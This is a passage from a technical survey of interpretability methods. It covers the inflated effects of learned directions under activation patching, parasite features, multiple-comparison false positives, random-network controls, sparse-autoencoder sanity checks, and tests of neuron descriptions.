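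Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where earlier components can't send information around the patched state at that token. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, but divides the stream into subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible rather than looking for the one with the largest effect. Values from independent subspaces can be combined more freely without producing abnormal states. In the three-neuron network, this criterion would count against separating e₂ + e₃ from the rest, because the values along that direction and of neuron 1 both depend entirely on x.

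## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state

The direction that DAS learned in the residual stream of GPT-2 small seemed faithful, but patching it changed the output more than patching the whole stream did.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a learned direction commonly changes the output more than patching the whole state. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods for locating concepts by how much their patches change the output. At every model size it covers, the median score of distributed alignment search (DAS) is two to three times that of whole-state patching. In another published result, a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%.

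Tanyel and Ayvaz show that simple geometry can make a learned direction change the output more than the whole state does, and that the size of the excess depends largely on the method's training objective. A larger effect therefore does not necessarily mean that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly, though researchers often interpret it that way.

### How the effects of parts add up

Let h be the state on one prompt, h′ the state on another, and D = h′ − h the difference. Let w be the gradient of the output measure, here the logit of the second prompt's answer minus that of the first's. To first order, which means treating the output as linear over the range of the patch, moving the state by v changes the output by w · v. Patching the whole state therefore has the effect w · D. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d · D)d, so its effect is

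e(d) = (w · d)(d · D).

For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, one for each dimension, the effects (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · D) sum to w · D, the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

To find the largest possible effect, let θ be the angle between w and D, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from D. Then

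e(d) = |w||D| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||D| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)].

The effect is largest when φ = θ/2, so the best direction lies halfway between the change in the state and the gradient. Its effect is (w · D + |w||D|)/2. If the whole state's effect, w · D, is positive, the ratio of the best direction's effect to it is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). When cos θ = 0.2, the best direction has three times the effect of the whole state.

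A two-dimensional example shows where the extra effect comes from. Suppose the two prompts' states differ by D = (1, 0), and the output is the dot product of the state with w = (1, 4.9). The cosine between D and w is 0.2, and patching the whole state changes the output by 1. The best direction is about (0.77, 0.63). Patching along it moves the state by (0.6, 0.49), which changes the output by 0.6 + 4.9 × 0.49, or about 3. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the state by (0.4, −0.49) and changes the output by about −2. The first patch has a large effect because it changes the second coordinate, where the prompts don't differ but the output is very sensitive.

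If w and D are perpendicular, the whole state has no effect to first order, but the direction halfway between them still has one. The direction in MLP 8, which has disconnected and dormant parts, is close to this case.

A part that changes the output more than the whole isn't necessarily spurious. A head can contribute more than its layer if another head in the layer opposes it, as head 10.7 opposes head 10.0 in GPT-2 small. Those heads are separate components that both operate in the unpatched model, whereas the opposition in the two-dimensional example exists only because we chose to split the state along those two directions.

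### Where the whole state is an exact reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching to measure how much effect the network itself produces at a location, because this kind of patching involves no training. In two cases, they know in advance that this effect exactly equals T, the total effect of changing the prompt. The first is patching a full layer at every token position, when the prompts have the same length. The second is patching the last layer's output at the final token, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

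Researchers have to measure the effect of the whole state at a single position in an earlier layer, because the output also depends on the other positions. This effect can exceed T. In Pythia-410m, patching the full states at the adjective and the verb of a film review moved the output by about 120% of T at two layers, so a mixture of two prompts can evidently push the model further than either prompt alone.

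The whole state is the wrong reference for some hypotheses. For example, a benchmark may require a patch to change one attribute of a city, such as its language, without changing the others. Copying the whole state changes all the attributes, so it should fail such a test however the model represents cities.

### Changing only the training objective

To test how much the objective matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on the final state of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks. They compared two objectives, starting each from the same three random directions. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, rewards raising the probability of the other prompt's answer. The second, a squared error, penalises any difference between the patch's effect and the total effect for that pair of prompts.

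A search found a direction whose effect reliably exceeded T in 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task. In 1,096 of those, cross-entropy training also produced one. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With the squared error, the median distance from T was only 3.0%.

The geometry explains these numbers well. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the state was 79.7 degrees, so a single direction can reach about 3.3 times T. The angle measured before training predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma 2, which compresses its final logits and which the linear approximation fits less well.

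Cross-entropy fell short of T mainly on prompts where the original answer was "ever". The models gave this word a probability well under 1%, so making it even less likely barely reduced the loss. But the output measure is a difference of logits, so it keeps rising as the logit of "ever" falls.

The same direction must also be used for every pair in a task, which can lower the maximum. If two pairs change the output along perpendicular directions, no single direction can fully reproduce both effects. This happened in indirect object identification with twenty names, where the best single direction stayed below T in every model. DAS exceeded T on this task too when it used subspaces of 16 or more dimensions.

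Testing on new examples doesn't reveal the inflation. In the version with two names, DAS still exceeded T on new sentence templates in all 13 models tested. A held-out test can detect a direction that works only on the training examples, but the geometry that produces the excess is much the same for new names in similar sentences.

### Effects inside the network

In six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to train directions at individual words in every second layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole state did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of T.

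Much of the excess depended on attention. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched word, even when copying the whole state would not. To measure this, the researchers repeated the patches with all later attention weights fixed at their original values. This removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

The table gives examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of T. The first four rows come from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the fifth from a sentence ending in "I felt very". For the whole state, the researchers used whichever was larger, its effect when patched alone or the effect it added when they also patched one other part of the sentence.

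| Patched state | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Changing the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moves the output by only a tenth of T. The direction DAS learns there has a larger effect, so judging by DAS alone, this state would seem to carry most of the sentiment. Fixing attention removes nearly all of the direction's extra effect. At the final state, fixing attention makes no difference because no attention layer follows.

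The researchers trained directions with a squared error loss. The learned effects were close to the target when it was the whole state's effect at each location, but usually too large when it was T. Training can therefore produce effects of very different sizes at the same location, so we can learn little about the network from the size alone.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should also measure the effect of the whole state at the same location. If the learned direction has the larger effect, the researcher should report the ratio and attribute the excess to the direction that training selected. If the whole state has no positive effect, the learned direction's effect isn't evidence that the network uses that location. They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention fixed.

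Their check doesn't change the order of CausalGym's ranking, but it does change how to interpret it. DAS scored above whole-state patching in 251 of 261 published comparisons, while the other methods, which are not trained to increase the effect, did so in 112 of 1,740. CausalGym's code also mistakenly swaps the token positions of the two prompts, which affects 19 tasks. After this was corrected, DAS still scored a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching on those tasks in five Pythia models. CausalGym's second measure subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

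The sentiment direction is a weaker example. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code, the direction scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval includes 100%, so the direction may not change the output more than the whole state does. The original researchers had also trained it only at the adjective but patched it at every position, so they never optimized it for the patch that produced the 109.8%.

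The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a spurious direction whose effect is as large as that of the whole state. In the three-neuron network from the previous section, patching along e₂ + e₃ has the same effect as patching all three neurons. The check flags this direction only if the researcher compares it with patching neurons 2 and 3 together, which has no effect. The result therefore depends on which neurons the researcher counts as the whole state.

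### Parasite features

A patch can also pass a causal test by linking two things that the model processes separately. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a spurious unit, called a parasite feature, that combines a direction separating the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

The main example is a false rule of English in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". The example starts with a model that handles number correctly and adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

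Suppose another coordinate controls the verb, where positive values produce "are" and singular subjects have a value of −0.5. In these two coordinates, "man" is (−1, −0.5) and "woman" is (1, −0.5). Patching "woman" into "man" along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 moves the state by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), so the model now outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

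With a rotation, as in ordinary DAS, the patch reads and writes along the same direction. A gender difference of 2 can then change the verb coordinate by at most 1, which wouldn't be enough if that coordinate were −3 for singular subjects. A general invertible linear map doesn't have this limit. It can read the difference along (1, 0) and write it along (1, 4), which moves the verb coordinate by 8.

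The amplification also magnifies small differences between nouns of the same gender. If masculine nouns range from −1.1 to −0.9, swapping one for another moves the verb coordinate by up to 0.8, which is harmless if that coordinate is at −3 but not if it is at −0.5. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can link the two directions whenever the variation within each class is small enough relative to the distance from the output boundary. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

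### Agreement and addition experiments

Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than DAS to look for parasite features in real models. The map rotates the state and then applies a linear transformation to the first two coordinates. The patch replaces one of the resulting coordinates.

In the agreement task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to make gender control verb number. It succeeded in Pythia-1b, where it was much more effective than a rotation, and in Qwen2-1.5B. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the map's log-odds score was 2.83, compared with 2.03 for a rotation. The map therefore multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other by about 17, and the rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did slightly better (2.53 against 2.46). Gender does not determine verb number, so the rotation's success suggests that ordinary DAS, which learns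 a rotation, can also find parasite features, though Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

The addition task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might add the final digits and carry 1 because their sum exceeds 9. If so, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such sums, but earlier researchers could not find the carry with rotations. The more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy.

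Three further results suggest that the map had not found the carry the model uses:

- When the researchers moved states around the map's two-dimensional plane, one direction separated prompts with a carry from those without, but the perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. In a control experiment on real subject-verb agreement, the same direction could do both.
- Removing the plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average.
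- The researchers could train the map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

The last result is the most convincing, because no sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry. If the search succeeds for 7 anyway, its success for 10 isn't evidence of a carry mechanism. The ablation is weaker evidence because other components might compensate for the missing plane. These results don't rule out a carry feature, which Llama could represent in a way the map can't capture.

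A fourth experiment used reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map made the topic (entertainment or food) determine whether Llama described the sentiment as positive or negative. On new words, it made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

### How parasites differ from silent pathways

The direction in MLP 8 relied on a silent pathway, which is nearly dormant on normal prompts. A parasite feature can instead involve two directions that are both active and useful in ordinary text, such as one for choosing "he" or "she" and another for choosing "is" or "are". The map adds a connection between them that the model doesn't have, so the feature needs neither a null space nor a dormant direction.

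A search for abnormal states could miss a parasite feature, because a patch that moves "man" towards a plural subject may produce a state that the model often reaches with other prompts. Sutter and colleagues regard the silent-pathway cases as one type of parasite feature, since these cases also join directions that don't normally work together.

Whole-state patching should show that the agreement rule is false. Both subjects are singular, so "is" should remain the more likely verb after the full state of "woman" is copied into "man". Whole-state patching can't test the carry in the same way, because the full state from 18 + 11 also contains information about the other digits, and the predicted answer of 81 isn't the answer to either prompt.

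### Maps that can match any algorithm

More flexible maps make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted invertible maps, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that every layer has states that can produce each possible output. Under the first assumption, the hidden state identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can rearrange the states input by input, much like a lookup table.

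The proof doesn't show that training can find such a map, so the researchers tested this using an invertible neural network as the map. They aligned the hidden states of randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters almost perfectly with an algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to choose the answer. The untrained models could not do the task, so they could not have been using the algorithm.

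The alignment didn't carry over to new names, since accuracy under patching was low when the training and test prompts used different sets of names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on flexible maps, although it won't detect an inflated linear direction.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result. In the 410-million-parameter model, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map succeeded almost perfectly throughout. However, a linear map may miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, which makes the restriction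 reasonable for now. But the inflated directions and the gender-to-verb results show that restricting maps to linear ones doesn't guarantee a faithful unit.

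## Interpretable units found in untrained networks

Researchers could make untrained Pythia models appear to follow an algorithm for indirect object identification by using a flexible enough map between the models' activations and the algorithm's variables. Fixed units can also give misleading results, even without a map, because some will match a concept by chance if a researcher checks enough of them.

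### False positives in large searches

Suppose that no unit in GPT-2 small carries a certain concept, and a researcher tests every unit at the usual 5% threshold. A unit then passes if chance alone would produce such a strong result at most 5% of the time. The expected number of false positives is 5% of the number of tests:

| Units tested | Number of tests | Expected false positives | Corrected threshold |
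|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 0.6 | 1 in 240 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 7.2 | 1 in 2,880 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | about 1,843 | 1 in 737,280 |

These averages hold even if the results for different units are correlated. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 46% for the layers and over 99.9% for the heads.

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. For neurons, the corrected threshold is about 1.4 in a million.

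The correction makes the researcher miss more real units. Suppose the scores of unrelated units follow a standard normal distribution, while the score of one real unit averages 3 with the same spread. At the 5% threshold, a unit needs a score above 1.64, and the real one passes 91% of the time. The correction raises the threshold to 4.69, which the real unit exceeds less than 5% of the time. Restoring the 91% rate would take about four times as many test examples.

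The correction also requires the number of tests, which is undefined for a search over directions. The alternative is to run the same search on a network that can't have learned the concept.

### Random networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for how many it tested.

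The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the 5% threshold without correction for multiple comparisons. Such a correction should remove these weak correlations, but it doesn't rule out results that are far better than guessing and no better than the same method achieves on a random network. These results can occur because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a classifier trained on those vectors may learn to separate "wonderful" from "terrible".

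The proposed test applies the whole method to the trained network and to B randomised ones. If T is the score of the explanation, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing each neuron of GPT-2 small separately at the corrected threshold would take 737,279 randomised networks. Letting T be the score of the best neuron in each network requires far fewer, because every random network then has as many chances of a good match as the trained one.

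The paper applies the test to three kinds of information, using 100 randomised networks each time:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** Classifiers on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on random models.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** Only the middle layers beat the random models. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.
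- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m:** The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After random layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and ended well above the random baseline.

The meaning of a significant result depends on which weights the control randomises. In the last experiment, the random models kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what training the later layers adds. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training matters at all.

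Even an explanation that beats every random network may not be the only one that fits. The paper gives the example of a network in which nodes A and B both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B or both nodes reproduces every output. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, but further interventions resolve the ambiguity. When X is 0, setting either node to 1 changes the output to 1, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results. The paper describes this kind of ambiguity as a deeper problem than false positives, and more random controls would not remove it.

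### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features that look interpretable even in random transformers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

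- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control in which the trained model received new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector each time

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones, so the scores are at least somewhat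 sensitive to training.

A simple calculation suggests why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work so well on random models. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of many concepts and only a few entries of z are nonzero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz, which contains the same few concepts, each with a new direction, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random MLP can make data easier to describe sparsely, but they leave open which effect matters more.

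Trained and random models differed more in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random models, because most of their features responded to one token or a few.

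One feature from layer 20 of a fully randomised model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing in common except that token. In random models, features that responded to more varied tokens generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Such features are better evidence of learning than a high average score.

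### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made part of the SAE random. One baseline froze the directions that detect features at random values, and another did the same for the directions that write features into the reconstruction. A third, called soft-frozen, let the directions that write features change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

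In tests on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the best baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs. They explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the SAEs, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment with single features. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

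Most of these close matches come from the soft-frozen baseline, which is only partly random because training can still change its directions a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

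The fully frozen baselines explained only about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. But in one comparison of concept detection, an SAE with random writing directions and an ordinary SAE both scored 0.70 (guessing scores 0.50). Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since the test uses the best of 73,728 features for each concept and some are bound to match by chance.

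Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

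### Selectivity and function

Even when a unit's response to a concept is not due to chance, the network may not depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

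Researchers measured how selective each unit was, then set it to zero and recorded the rise in the network's loss. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to raise the loss less.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about single units. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They labelled each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by comparing the image regions that activated the unit with objects located by a separate vision model. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

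| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy on all scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on it to 53.0%.

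The last column helps reconcile the two studies. Morcos and colleagues measured damage to the whole network, which hides damage to a single class. If a network with 365 equally common classes could no longer recognise one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points. This explanation is weaker for a network with ten classes, like the one with the negative correlation.

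The studies also measured different properties. A unit that responds to snow may help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity is low even though its concept is clear. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest concepts were important to many classes. They also chose units by how much damage removing them did, then looked at what those units responded to. Their results show that some interpretable units matter, but not that researchers can find the important units by looking for selective ones.

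Bau and colleagues also manipulated units in a network that generates images of outdoor church scenes. Removing 20 units associated with trees eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings but not to the sky. These experiments are much stronger evidence of what the units do than the labels alone.

Removing one unit at a time overlooks units that have backups, and it can't show whether a network needs selective units at all. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training objective to control how selective units became. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), these experiments showed that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early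 training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important in the first epochs (passes through the training data), so a trained network may contain selective units that mattered mainly during training.

### Tests of neuron descriptions

Language models can now describe more neurons than anyone can check. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8.

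When a description implied that a neuron should be active, the neuron was active 64% of the time. A neuron with the description "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active.

The original scores missed such errors because each one used only ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it. The description would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

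Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected behaviour related to their descriptions. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they could run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's value with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer "2001". Groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions generally had no more effect than random groups, except for descriptions about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects.

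They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, and concluded that single neurons are not the best unit for explaining behaviour. The test is demanding, though, because a neuron may respond to years without playing a part in this task. Arora and colleagues later explained subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons, which they chose by estimated effect instead of by description.

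Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the scores themselves. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and either removed half of them at random or added as many wrong ones. A useful score should fall in both cases, because the first description has become too narrow and the second too broad. Their example is a neuron that responds to dogs and cats, in a set of six pictures of which three show pets:

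| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". Only the last identifies the right description. Five of the 18 scores tested passed both checks: this overlap measure, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when it was calculated from a mixture of top and random examples, the method Bills and colleagues had used.

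Rare concepts caused most of the failures. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 100,000 inputs, and a description covers those 10 and another 10 that don't activate it. The description is correct for 99.99% of inputs, but its overlap score is 0.5. Plain accuracy is therefore a particularly bad measure for SAE features, which are rarely active by design. A score that passes both checks can detect a description that is too broad or too narrow, but passing doesn't show that the network uses the neuron.

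### A null distribution for a tabular model

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, show how to build a correction into the search. They looked for units that respond to a single diagnosis in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The data described emergency patients, and the tasks included predicting whether a patient would need intensive care. Although Knauer and Rodner call the units neurons, they are coordinates of the model's embeddings, with 192 in each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in total.

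For each diagnosis, all N units were ranked by how much information their activations carried about it. A unit's surprisal for that diagnosis is −log r, where r is the share of units that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for the diagnosis is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C diagnoses.

If units and diagnoses have no special connection and all the scores are independent, then r is uniformly distributed when N is large, and a selectivity of at least s has probability (1 − s)^(C−1). Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of r and this probability by 2NC because they apply two tests to each unit-diagnosis pair.

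They then tested the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each of four tasks:

| Prediction task | Diagnosis group | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospital admission | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

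Two of the four pairs were significant. The last pair had the highest possible surprisal, but significance under this correction depends entirely on selectivity. Surprisal can never be significant because the smallest possible r is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always more than 1.

Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their assumption of independence ignores links between layers and between related diagnoses, and that no unit responded almost exclusively to one diagnosis. They also didn't change any unit to see whether the predictions changed. If the assumptions hold, the two significant results are evidence of an association that chance is unlikely to explain, but they aren't evidence that the units have a function. Repeating the search on a randomised TabPFN would test whether training produced the association.

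### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They argue that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at the level where their method gave a promising result, and they cite the contrast between Morcos's and Bau's results as a warning against this.

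Researchers who choose one level of analysis should also test the levels next to it. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the information is still present in the other neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. A researcher who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour.

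Hu and colleagues also recommend reconsidering the choice of unit after working out a mechanism, to see which parts stay the same in other models or training runs. Individual SAE features may change between runs while the subspaces they span remain similar, which would be a reason to choose the subspace as the unit.

Testing several levels also increases the number of comparisons. If a researcher tests every layer, head and neuron in GPT-2 small and reports whichever level gives the best result, the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover all 37,020 tests, not just those at the reported level. The researcher can avoid most of this added correction by choosing the level on one set of prompts and testing it on another.
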